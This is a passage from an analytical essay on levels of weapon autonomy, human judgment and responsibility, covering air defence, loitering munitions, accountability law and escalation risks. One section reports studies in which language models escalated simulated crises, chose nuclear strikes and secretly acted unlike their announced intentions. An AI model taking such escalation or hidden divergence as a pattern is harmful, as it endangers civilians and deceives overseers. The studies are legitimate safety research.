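An operator could instead cancel every attack that looks even slightly doubtful. This may do little harm in the case of the truck if the drone can keep following it, but a Patriot crew that holds fire against a real anti-radiation missile could be killed. The value of a veto therefore depends on how much harm a mistaken veto would do, as well as on the time available.

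Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial processes. People can shut down a process by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. When a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

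Hawley objects to using automatic fire, a mode made for large salvos of ballistic missiles, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. He accepts that such a salvo could overwhelm people who tried to control each shot, and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause harm.

A veto also cannot help when the machine fails to act. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an incoming Scud, and the crew had no launch to cancel. A government report quoted by the AI Incident Database traced the failure to a software fault that made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, the system was searching the wrong part of the sky.

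## Who decides, and who is responsible, when limits are set in advance (level 4)?

At level 4, people set the type of target, the area, the duration and the rules beforehand, and the system then chooses and attacks individual targets within those limits without further human approval. At level 3, by contrast, a person watches the system and can stop it. Annett and Giordano call level 4 conditional autonomy and expect it to spread responsibility across everyone who builds, approves and uses the system.

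A commander can settle many questions hours ahead, such as whether enemy tanks are lawful targets, but not whether a family will be standing next to one. The worry that "nobody is responsible" for the result can mean that the people involved feel less responsible, that it would be unfair to blame any of them, or that no court could convict them. Experiments modestly support the first claim. The claim that blaming anyone would be unfair is weaker at this level, but convicting somebody of a war crime would often be difficult.

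### Weapons that already work within preset limits

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn against treating a whole system as autonomous because some of its functions are. A drone that flies itself but needs a person to release its missile does not reach level 4 (conditional autonomy) in its use of force.

Some loitering munitions operate at level 4. These weapons circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals. Its crew decides where and when to launch it and which signals count as hostile, and it attacks a matching radar without further approval. The Harop, a later model, can also send video to an operator who can call off the attack, so the human's role varies among loitering munitions.

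Air defence systems can move from level 3 to level 4 without any change to their software. Patriot's automatic mode is at level 3 when its operators have time to stop a shot, but against a fast enough missile their only real decision is whether to switch the mode on. A researcher at Hamburg University of Technology notes that anti-missile systems often work without a human in or on the loop (Wood, 2026). So do active protection systems, which defend vehicles against incoming weapons.

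Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is a similar weapon. According to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, it is designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules set beforehand. It describes this as supervised autonomy, which the US directive on autonomous weapons permits for some urgent defence, so Octopus is close to the border between levels 3 and 4. The drones it targets carry no crew, but falling wreckage can still kill people.

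Full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, The Cipher Brief reports. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy for narrower tasks, such as navigating through jamming or guiding the last part of an attack. For the latter, the operator typically picks out a vehicle on the screen and commits the drone to it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps following the vehicle and completes the attack.

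In such an attack, a person looks at a specific vehicle and decides to attack it shortly before impact. Nobody does this when a munition has been searching an area by itself for hours. Still, if the link fails when the drone is 600 metres away and flying at 20 metres a second, the operator's information is 30 seconds old at impact. In that time, a soldier could raise his hands or a civilian car could pull up alongside.

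The pressure to reduce the human role further comes partly from losses among drone operators. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukraine needs to get operators off the battlefield. The near-term aim is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the eventual aim is full autonomy. A remote operator can make the same decisions as one at the front, so only full autonomy would remove human judgment from the attack.

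### What can a commander judge six hours ahead?

Suppose a commander approves a six-hour mission at noon in which four loitering munitions may attack tanks inside a marked valley. A reconnaissance flight that morning found the valley's two villages empty. The munitions recognize tanks by their radar image, engine noise and ground vibration, but according to the manual, a large tracked tractor can sometimes produce a similar pattern. The commander accepts this risk because nobody is farming there.

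At hour four, shelling drives 60 people out of a nearby town and into the valley. Some ride on a trailer behind a tracked tractor. The operator who launched the munitions hears about the families over the radio but cannot recall the munitions. Twenty minutes later, one of the munitions hits the tractor.

| Question | At hour zero | At hour four |
|---|---|---|
| Are enemy tanks lawful targets? | The commander can answer | The answer is the same |
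| How often do the sensors confuse tractors with tanks? | Tests can give an estimate | The estimate is the same |
| Are there civilians in the valley? | The commander can only forecast | The forecast has turned out wrong |
| Is the likely harm to civilians excessive? | No, if the valley stays empty | Somebody has to judge again |
| Is this vehicle a tank? | The vehicle has not arrived | Somebody has to look |
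| Is anyone trying to surrender? | Nobody is there yet | Somebody has to look |

The commander could properly answer the first two questions in advance. The answers to the next two depended on a forecast, and the last two were about people and vehicles that had not yet arrived.

At noon, the commander could have covered some of this gap with a rule, such as an order for the munitions to break off if they detected people on foot. But that rule wouldn't have worked here, because the munitions' sensors couldn't detect people. It also wouldn't have let anyone weigh the importance of stopping one tank against the danger to a particular group of people.

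It matters a great deal whether the commander should have expected the families. If the valley contained the only road out of a town under threat, the commander could have known at noon that people might come, even though nobody could have known that 60 would arrive at four o'clock.

That risk increases with the length of the mission. If the chance that civilians will enter the valley is 3 per cent in each hour, it is about 17 per cent over six hours. A commander who approves a six-hour mission because the form offers that option has also made a judgment about the risk to civilians, perhaps without realizing it.

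Rechecking the valley every hour would reduce the danger. If civilians are equally likely to enter at any time and then stay, they will spend an average of three hours there before an unchecked mission ends, but only half an hour before the next hourly check. The checks would need a fresh picture of the valley and a working link to the munitions, but commanders may want autonomous weapons because the enemy keeps cutting such links.

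### Does setting limits amount to control?

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people keep meaningful control as long as they are in the policy loop and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do.

A weapon's hardware rules out some results, since a drone that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building. A commander can also limit the weapon by choosing times and places where civilians are unlikely to be, and by setting the readings that the sensors must agree on before an attack. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers. He says a commander could keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are not out in their vehicles.

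Wood says that if a soldier sends such a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, each attack carries out the soldier's will, even though the soldier doesn't know which vehicles are there. He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows that civilians may be inside and cannot control where the fragments go, but still controls the grenade.

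Wood's opponents include the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions for meaningful control. A system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands what is at stake. They think autonomous weapons are likely to fail the first condition because the weapons can't adjust to the many morally important features of their surroundings.

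Wood answers with the example of a thermostat that he sets in the morning and can't change later. A colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous is coming for a meeting, but the thermostat cools the office because Wood is wearing a thick sweater. Although the thermostat has no information about the colleague, Wood says it is still under his control and he is at fault for forgetting.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody controls the weapon, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody judged the attack. In the story, Wood could have thought of the colleague when he set the thermostat. If the colleague had come unannounced at midday, nobody would have weighed the danger to him, even if Wood had set the thermostat well. The families in the valley are more like that unexpected visitor. The commander controlled the munitions in Wood's sense, but no one considered whether to attack that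 tractor.

The valley case suggests that what Annett and Giordano call "upstream design authority" can replace judgment at the point of action on stable questions, such as what the sensors can distinguish, but not on facts that change during the mission. Wood partly allows for this. He says precautions will probably have to grow as the gap between launch and impact grows, and he wants narrow limits on time and area. His argument also depends on people acting in good faith and on the weapon not continuing to learn in the field.

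Groups such as Human Rights Watch want human control over each attack, a requirement that Wood says would ban existing missile defences. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which does not by itself settle the dispute.

Wood also thinks that advisory software can weaken judgment more than an autonomous weapon does. Before launching a weapon, a commander has to think through the whole mission, including who might be nearby. An officer with an advisory system sees the machine's recommendation before thinking about the case. Wood offers no experiment comparing the two. Advance planning can also become careless. After many successful missions, a commander may approve the next one by copying the last set of limits, which would be an example of the deference that Annett and Giordano expect at level 4.

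### Five people and one tractor

Many people contributed to the strike in the valley. A data supplier sold the developer thousands of recordings of military vehicles but very few of tracked tractors, and disclosed the shortage in the contract. The developer trained the system on these recordings and put the warning about tractors in the manual. A tester tried the system on 20 tractors, and it correctly rejected all of them. The commander read the test report and approved the mission. The operator launched the munitions as ordered.

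Each of them can argue that somebody else was responsible. The supplier delivered what the developer ordered, the developer gave a warning, and the tester reported a true result. The commander relied on the test, and the operator could not stop the attack.

The test was weaker than it looked, because a system that mistakes one tractor in 20 for a tank would still get through 20 tractors without an error about 36 per cent of the time. It would almost never get through 200 without one. If the tester reported only that the system had "passed", the commander had good reason to be more confident than the evidence allowed. If the report gave the number of tractors and the commander ignored it, more of the fault lies with the commander.

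Somebody also decided to buy a munition that could not be recalled after launch, perhaps because it was cheaper or because an enemy might exploit the recall link. That person is not on the list of five, and an inquiry that began with the launch would probably never reach them.

Each person can be fully responsible even when others contributed. Two people who push a car off a cliff together are each fully guilty. Likewise, the tester may be entirely to blame for a careless test, and the commander for a careless approval. How much blame each deserves depends on what their job required and what they knew at the time. If everyone met a reasonable standard, the deaths were an accident of a kind that also happens with ordinary weapons.

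### Do people feel less responsible?

The most relevant military experiments come from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play drone operators using a simulated radar display. In the difficult rounds, it showed one enemy and up to three groups of ten allies close by. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If the cadet attacked, the nearby allies had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of dying, depending on how close they were. With ten allies at 50 per cent risk, the expected loss was five whether or not the cadet attacked, but with ten at 10 per cent, the expected loss from an attack was only one.

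The cadets did the task with three amounts of help, each in a separate block of rounds. With the least help, the display only marked the danger zone around the enemy. In another block, it also showed the risk to allies on a coloured scale, and in another, the system recommended whether to attack. After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the least help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, although the difference between 72 and 59 was not statistically significant.

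The amount of help accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ratings after the researchers had removed stable differences between cadets (partial eta squared = 0.36), which is a large effect by the usual standards. But the cadets knew what the question measured, and they may have thought it proper to share credit with a system that had helped them.

The researchers also used a less direct measure, the cadets' estimates of time. People judge the time between an action and its result to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when their body moves involuntarily. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains how this effect, called intentional binding, may reveal the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In that study's flight simulation, the sense of agency fell as automation increased. But the cadets' time estimates did not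 change significantly with the amount of help, and neither did how often they attacked.

A later experiment from the same academy found a much smaller change in ratings. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide on a drone attack, with and without an AI recommendation. The average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, a drop of 3 per cent of the 200-point scale. The partial eta squared was again large, at 0.25, because this small shift was fairly consistent.

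Time pressure lowered the ratings from 73 to 71, and by slightly more in the morally difficult cases. Participants attacked in about 60 per cent of those cases, and the paper reports no effect of the AI on that figure. Soldiers with machine advice in the two Belgian experiments reported feeling less responsible, but the experiments did not find that they became more willing to attack.

In both, the participant still made the final choice, so neither tested level 4. Level 4 is closer to a commander making a decision that someone else carries out. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested this arrangement with civilian women in groups of three. One gave orders, one pressed the key and one received real, painful electric shocks, and all three took turns in each role. The person giving orders earned five cents for each shock.

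The women rated themselves 81.5 per cent responsible when they gave orders, 89 per cent when they freely chose to press the key themselves, and 41 per cent when they followed orders. The difference between the first two ratings was not significant. So most of those who gave orders accepted responsibility when asked, but the women's time estimates indicated no more sense of agency when they gave an order than when they watched somebody else choose.

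In a second experiment, Caspar and colleagues added a condition in which the other woman's screen showed a random order, which might not match the commander's choice. The commanders' ratings fell from 90 to 64 per cent. Of these results, this is the closest to conditional autonomy, because a level 4 commander also can't predict exactly what will follow from a decision. But a weapon that follows its limits most of the time is much more predictable than a random order, so ratings would probably fall less at level 4.

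The results on behaviour were inconsistent. In the first experiment, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they chose to give with their own hands (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In the second, they gave more with their own hands (36.3 against 31.3). The researchers suggest that the second result differed because the victim could no longer tell who had decided, so the person pressing the key could appear to be following the commander's orders. If that is right, people behave worse when others can't trace a decision to them, whether they give the order or press the key.

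Studies of cheating suggest the same thing. Scientific American reports that, in research with thousands of participants, people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to AI, especially when they could give instructions that didn't openly ask for dishonesty. A level 4 commander also sets aims without specifying each act. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers say that people given blatantly dishonest instructions fully complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, whereas the AI models usually did. Replacing a subordinate with a machine can therefore remove someone who might have refused.

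*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* found that people who attributed more responsibility to an AI were also more likely to involve it in dividing money. This may be because delegating makes people feel less responsible, or because people delegate when they want to feel less responsible. These studies of delegation, unlike the two experiments at the Belgian academy, did not test soldiers, so they can't show how people delegate when they have military training and may face an inquiry.

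### Is anybody fairly to blame?

The experiments can't show who deserves blame, because a person can feel innocent and still deserve it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody would deserve it. He held that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives a short version of Sparrow's central example. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the AI that flies it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Sparrow argued that the designers are not to blame if they warned that the system might choose wrongly, and that the general is not to blame if his orders did not determine its choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. This leaves a responsibility gap, a wrong for which no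 one can fairly be blamed.

The argument fits level 4 less well than it fits Sparrow's aircraft. The aircraft acts for its own reasons and defies the purpose of its mission, whereas the munition in the valley followed its instructions and mistook a tractor for a tank. Schraagen (2024) summarizes the common objection to autonomous weapons as the worry that no human can be held accountable if none is involved, but at level 4 humans are heavily involved before launch.

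The usual reply to Sparrow is that commanders answer for what they authorize. A commander who releases a weapon known to confuse tractors with tanks risks the lives of anyone who might drive a tractor there, and is to blame if that risk was unreasonable when the weapon was released. If the risk was reasonable, the deaths are terrible, but there may be no wrongdoing for anyone to answer for, and so no gap in responsibility. Sparrow considered this reply. He accepted that officers can answer for artillery shells that go astray, but thought that holding them responsible becomes less fair as a weapon's behaviour depends less on their orders.

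The reply works best when the commander knew how the weapon fails. If nobody could have predicted the failure, the blame has to fall on the decision to use an unpredictable weapon at all, which is often fair. But the people who made that decision may have made it years earlier and far from the valley, and many of them may have acted on one another's assurances.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that one person receives too much blame. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little real control takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator in the valley, who knew about the families for twenty minutes before the strike, is an obvious candidate. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after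 the second Patriot shootdown may be a real example, if Hawley is right that training and commanders had encouraged what he did.

Experiments suggest that people treat blame as something to divide up. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that the more blame people put on one party, human or machine, the less they put on the other. A government that describes a strike as an AI error may therefore reduce the public's anger at the commander, even though the description doesn't change what the commander did.

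### Can anybody be convicted?

Command responsibility, the doctrine that makes military commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control, may not apply here. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. No soldier committed a crime in the valley, and a munition can't have criminal intent.

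A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly, which requires proof of the commander's own state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the charge could be intentionally attacking civilians or launching an attack knowing that it would cause them clearly excessive harm. A commander who honestly believed that the valley would stay empty committed neither crime, even if the belief was careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard would help the prosecutor only if the commander had thought about fleeing families and approved the mission anyway.

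Even if prosecutors cannot prove a war crime, national military law can punish lesser offences, such as neglect of duty, and a careless tester or commander could also lose their job.

The law of war also imposes duties before and during an attack. An article of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. In the valley, this became apparent to the operator, who couldn't recall the weapon. If nobody is monitoring a munition, it might not become apparent to anyone. The same article requires planners to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods, so a court could ask why the commander chose a six-hour mission with a weapon that nobody could recall.

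A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying a guilty individual. The claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The first part is usually easy, because the acts of a country's armed forces count as its own. The second can fail, because a reasonable mistake made after proper precautions may not break any obligation. A successful claim leads to remedies such as compensation rather than imprisonment.

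Finding a court with the power to hear the case can also be hard. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on the merits. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian dead, without admitting legal liability.

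## What is lost when nobody deliberates at the moment of action (level 5)?

At level 5, a system adapts to events and directs its own actions in complex surroundings. In Annett and Giordano's table, people keep strategic oversight but take no part at the moment the system acts. The system can also choose what kind of target to attack, a choice that a commander makes in advance at level 4. In the earlier example, the system chose trucks that it had linked to missile launchers.

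The main loss is a person's last chance to notice that the plan no longer fits the facts. It is harder to say whether this would also make wars start or spread more easily, because the evidence comes from reasoning and games. Supporters of high autonomy reply that human approval is sometimes too slow. They have a good case in missile defence, but missile defence requires a much narrower system than one at level 5.

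### Does anything work at level 5 yet?

No publicly known weapon clearly operates at level 5. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, reports that the US Navy's Aegis system can go from detecting a target to launching a missile without human help. But Aegis follows if-then statements that its operators write before a deployment, about such things as a track's speed, altitude and reply to an identification query. That places it at level 3 or 4. A level 5 version would have to determine on its own what counts as a threat.

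An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that systems now entering service can handle targeting, firing and guidance with no human at any step. The article doesn't name the systems, and its description would also fit a level 4 loitering munition. According to *Principles into Practice*, British policy states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems.

Some software comes closer to level 5 than any weapon does. The Cipher Brief cites Anthropic's description of Mythos as an AI model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in computer programs with little or no human input, although a person still sets the task.

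### The last minute before a strike

Suppose an armed drone is one minute from one of the trucks, and an officer is watching the video. She might notice that the truck is parked beside a half-dug irrigation trench. The rules don't mention trenches, because nobody was thinking about irrigation when they wrote them. She could also weigh news that arrived after the order, for example that the two governments began ceasefire talks an hour ago.

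She could hold back from a strike the rules allow. If the driver looked about sixteen, she might wait or let him go, since the law of war does not require her to kill everyone she lawfully could. Afterwards, an inquiry could ask her what she saw and why she acted, and compare her answers with the video.

Designers could build some of this into the system. It could search for trenches, receive news of ceasefires and treat raised hands as surrender. But each addition covers only a case somebody anticipated, and a broad mission in a complex setting will produce others. The system's log could also record every sensor reading yet contain no reason that an inquiry could question.

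In their 2025 essay, Annett and Giordano accept that human involvement causes delay but argue that the delay can allow more accurate judgment. Whether it does depends on how the person uses the time. They also claim, without testing it, that only human reasoning can assess whether the harm from an attack is proportionate.

At level 5, a system that judges its strikes by the same data that prompted them can also carry its errors over to new targets. If it destroys 20 trucks and missile launches then fall by half, it may infer that the trucks mattered and start attacking a second type. But launches may have fallen because the enemy paused to move its launchers. Annett and Giordano warn that the risk of escalation rises when actions rest on data that the system has validated itself.

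People also make terrible decisions at the moment of action. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and he authorized his men to fire. As he recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

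Ramos thinks that AI software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. His experience shows one benefit of having a person decide, because he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. It doesn't show that a machine would have done worse that day.

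### What did Stanislav Petrov do?

The best-known case of a person doubting a machine in time is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

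Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but he was far from certain that the alarm was false. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov compared the machine's report with something outside it, as the officer watching the truck could. He used his understanding of how the United States would start a nuclear war, and he had the chance to do so because the satellites only gave a warning and any response had to go through people. Leins argues in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* that somebody who merely supervises an active system would almost certainly be unable to pause and question it as Petrov did. At level 5, nobody would be in a position to try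 to pause and question the system.

Petrov's case cannot show how often people make the right decision, and people remember it because he was right. If false alarms are 100 times as common as attacks, an officer who dismisses every warning will be right 99 per cent of the time but wrong when it matters most. Petrov had better reasons than that, but we cannot tell good judgment from a habit of disbelief by the outcome alone.

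The case doesn't prove that he prevented a nuclear war either. His job was to report, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. Engineers could also turn his reasons into a rule, such as treating a launch of fewer than 20 missiles as unconfirmed until radar detects it. But somebody has to think of that rule before it is needed, and a rule based on one false alarm may not help with the next one.

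### How could two defensive systems start a war?

Annett and Giordano list escalation among the risks of level 5, but they don't work through an exchange between two automated systems. In a hypothetical exchange, two countries, North and South, each let a level 5 system defend their side of a strait, and each system responds to the other within 20 seconds.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A North patrol drone crashes because of an engine fault. North's system infers that South shot it down and jams South's radars. |
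| 20 seconds | South's system treats the jamming as the start of an attack and sends armed drones towards the jammers. |
| 40 seconds | North's system detects the drones and strikes the base they came from. |
| 60 seconds | South's system fires at North's missile batteries before they can fire again. |
| 10 minutes | The two defence ministers receive their first briefings. |

Each response is defensible given the data the system had. At one move every 20 seconds, the systems could make 30 moves before the ministers hear about the first. By then both countries have casualties to avenge, and neither minister knows about the engine fault.

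Such an exchange grows if each reply is stronger than the attack before it, and dies out if each is weaker. If each system replies with 120 per cent of the force it received, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the original attack. At 80 per cent, the tenth reply has about a tenth of the original force.

Misjudgment can make systems escalate even when both governments have programmed them for restraint. Suppose both countries program their systems to reply with 10 per cent less force than they receive, but each system overestimates the other's attacks by 25 per cent. Each reply is then 12.5 per cent stronger than the attack it answers (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125), and the tenth reply is more than three times as strong as the original attack.

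That calculation does not depend on speed, and two governments that misjudged each other in the same way would escalate too. But if each move took a day, they would have ten days to find the crashed drone, call each other or decide not to retaliate. The automated systems would make the same ten moves in just over three minutes. The danger therefore comes from a tendency to escalate combined with too little time for anyone to correct it.

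### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have looked for that tendency by having language models, the software behind chatbots, play out international crises. Many of these games involve nuclear weapons, which makes them an extreme test rather than a reflection of announced government plans. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that US policy bars federal agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

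*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. In each game, a single model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started some games peacefully and others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

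None of the models significantly reduced the level of conflict over the 14 days, even when the game began peacefully. The level sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not easily predict when. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear attack in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose it about 7 per cent of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." All of these models are now several generations old.

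Newer models played a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

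GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different stories that came with them. The samples are also small, as GPT-5.2 played its rivals only four times without a deadline and eight times with one.

A side reached all-out nuclear war in three cases. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a step below it, and the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaces a player's choice with a more extreme one, raised that choice to all-out war. As with the engine fault in the strait, the other side saw the action but could not see that it was an accident. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other chose a milder action only 25 per cent of the time.

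The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from what each study counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the game itself, where the models faced a hostile rival for many turns and could win or lose.

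The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This makes it harder to validate a model before deployment, which Annett and Giordano recommend at level 5. If a model threatens nuclear force in one run out of five on average, a single test has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and a series of five tests still has about a one in three chance.

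The models also answered the same question differently for different countries. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that the difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

None of these studies recreates a war. Jensen and colleagues' models could not consult an ally or ask for more information, and when they could reject all the listed options, they did so in 19 per cent of their answers to escalation questions. Payne's models played fictional leaders with assigned personalities, including one described as unpredictable. Neither study included human players, so neither can show whether people would have been more careful. Payne cites an earlier comparison, though, in which models were more aggressive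 than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

Most importantly for the escalation argument, the simulations took place in turns. Players had as long as they needed, and nobody could attack twice while the other side was still thinking. The studies therefore give some evidence that models tend to escalate, but they do not test what happens when models escalate faster than governments can follow.

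### When is there no time to ask?

Waiting for a person to decide can be dangerous. Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional American destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Because it is peacetime, the crew have set Aegis to require human approval. By the time the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship.

The story assumes the crew detect the missiles very late, but arithmetic supports its point. At three times the speed of sound, a missile near sea level travels about a kilometre a second. If radar detects it 25 kilometres away and the ship must fire at least 10 seconds before impact, the crew have 15 seconds to identify the missile and approve the shot. If eight missiles arrive together, they have less than two seconds for each.

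The Navy keeps a deliberate human step before Aegis fires, including a keyed switch that blocks the missile launchers. Operators told Montgomery that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer. They also distrusted the system, partly because they didn't fully understand how its if-then statements interacted. Montgomery argues that human approval becomes more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. But the Patriot shootdowns show that automatic fire can also kill friendly aircrew, so the better setting depends on whether missiles or friendly aircraft are more likely to appear.

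The argument from speed is strongest when the task is short, covers a limited area and defends against an attack already under way. Aegis can do this with rules its crew wrote beforehand, and the crew can restore the human step when the attack ends. The system doesn't need to choose new kinds of targets or reinterpret its mission, so the case for automatic missile defence does not extend to level 5.

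Speed is a weaker reason to remove the human when the rest of the task takes longer. If a ship has 15 seconds to respond and approval takes 10 of them, removing the human frees two-thirds of the time. If a drone needs 20 minutes to reach a truck and approval takes two more, removing the human saves only 9 per cent of the total. Headquarters could also ask for approval while the drone is on its way and lose no time.

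The Cipher Brief adds that an opponent may let its systems act without waiting for a person, which would put a more cautious country at a disadvantage. Its best evidence concerns computer networks. According to an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, attackers took about a year on average to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2021, and less than a day in 2026. If a person must approve each repair, an attacker may exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

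The article separates actions that people can reverse, such as the repair of an isolated computer, from those they cannot, such as a lethal strike. A bad repair may shut down a service until somebody restores it. The article does not argue for full autonomy in lethal decisions. It also presents no evidence for its claim that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States.

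Even if that claim is true, an opponent's speed matters only in tasks where the faster side wins, such as shooting down a missile. Deciding whether farmers' trucks are military targets isn't such a task, because a side that reaches the wrong answer sooner destroys more civilian trucks.

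## Does judgment shrink steadily from one level to the next?

Annett and Giordano's table, read from top to bottom, suggests that each step up in autonomy leaves people less room for judgment. Experiments give some support to a downward trend, but they can't show that the loss is steady, and most tested students on fairly simple tasks. A more basic problem with the scale is that one system can do several jobs at different levels at the same time.

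Annett and Giordano themselves qualify the simple reading by tying risk to weak human engagement rather than to autonomy itself. They want commanders to adjust the level of autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. This advice doesn't settle the case of the truck under the tarpaulin, because the risk is high and time is short.

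The qualification also makes the table harder to test, because the table then fits both a good outcome when people stay engaged at level 4 and a mistake when they stop thinking at level 1. The claim that more autonomy usually weakens engagement is easier to test, and researchers have measured something close to it.

### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which combined the results of earlier studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains the idea behind it by comparing automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. More automation should improve people's results and reduce their workload while it works, but make their results worse when it fails.

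The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments from 1990 onwards, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers started from the four functions in the 2000 scale, which run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within one function or took on a later function. For example, medical software that recommends a treatment would rank above software that only diagnoses the illness.

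The researchers then ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how well that ranking matched the ranking by amount of automation. A score of 1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
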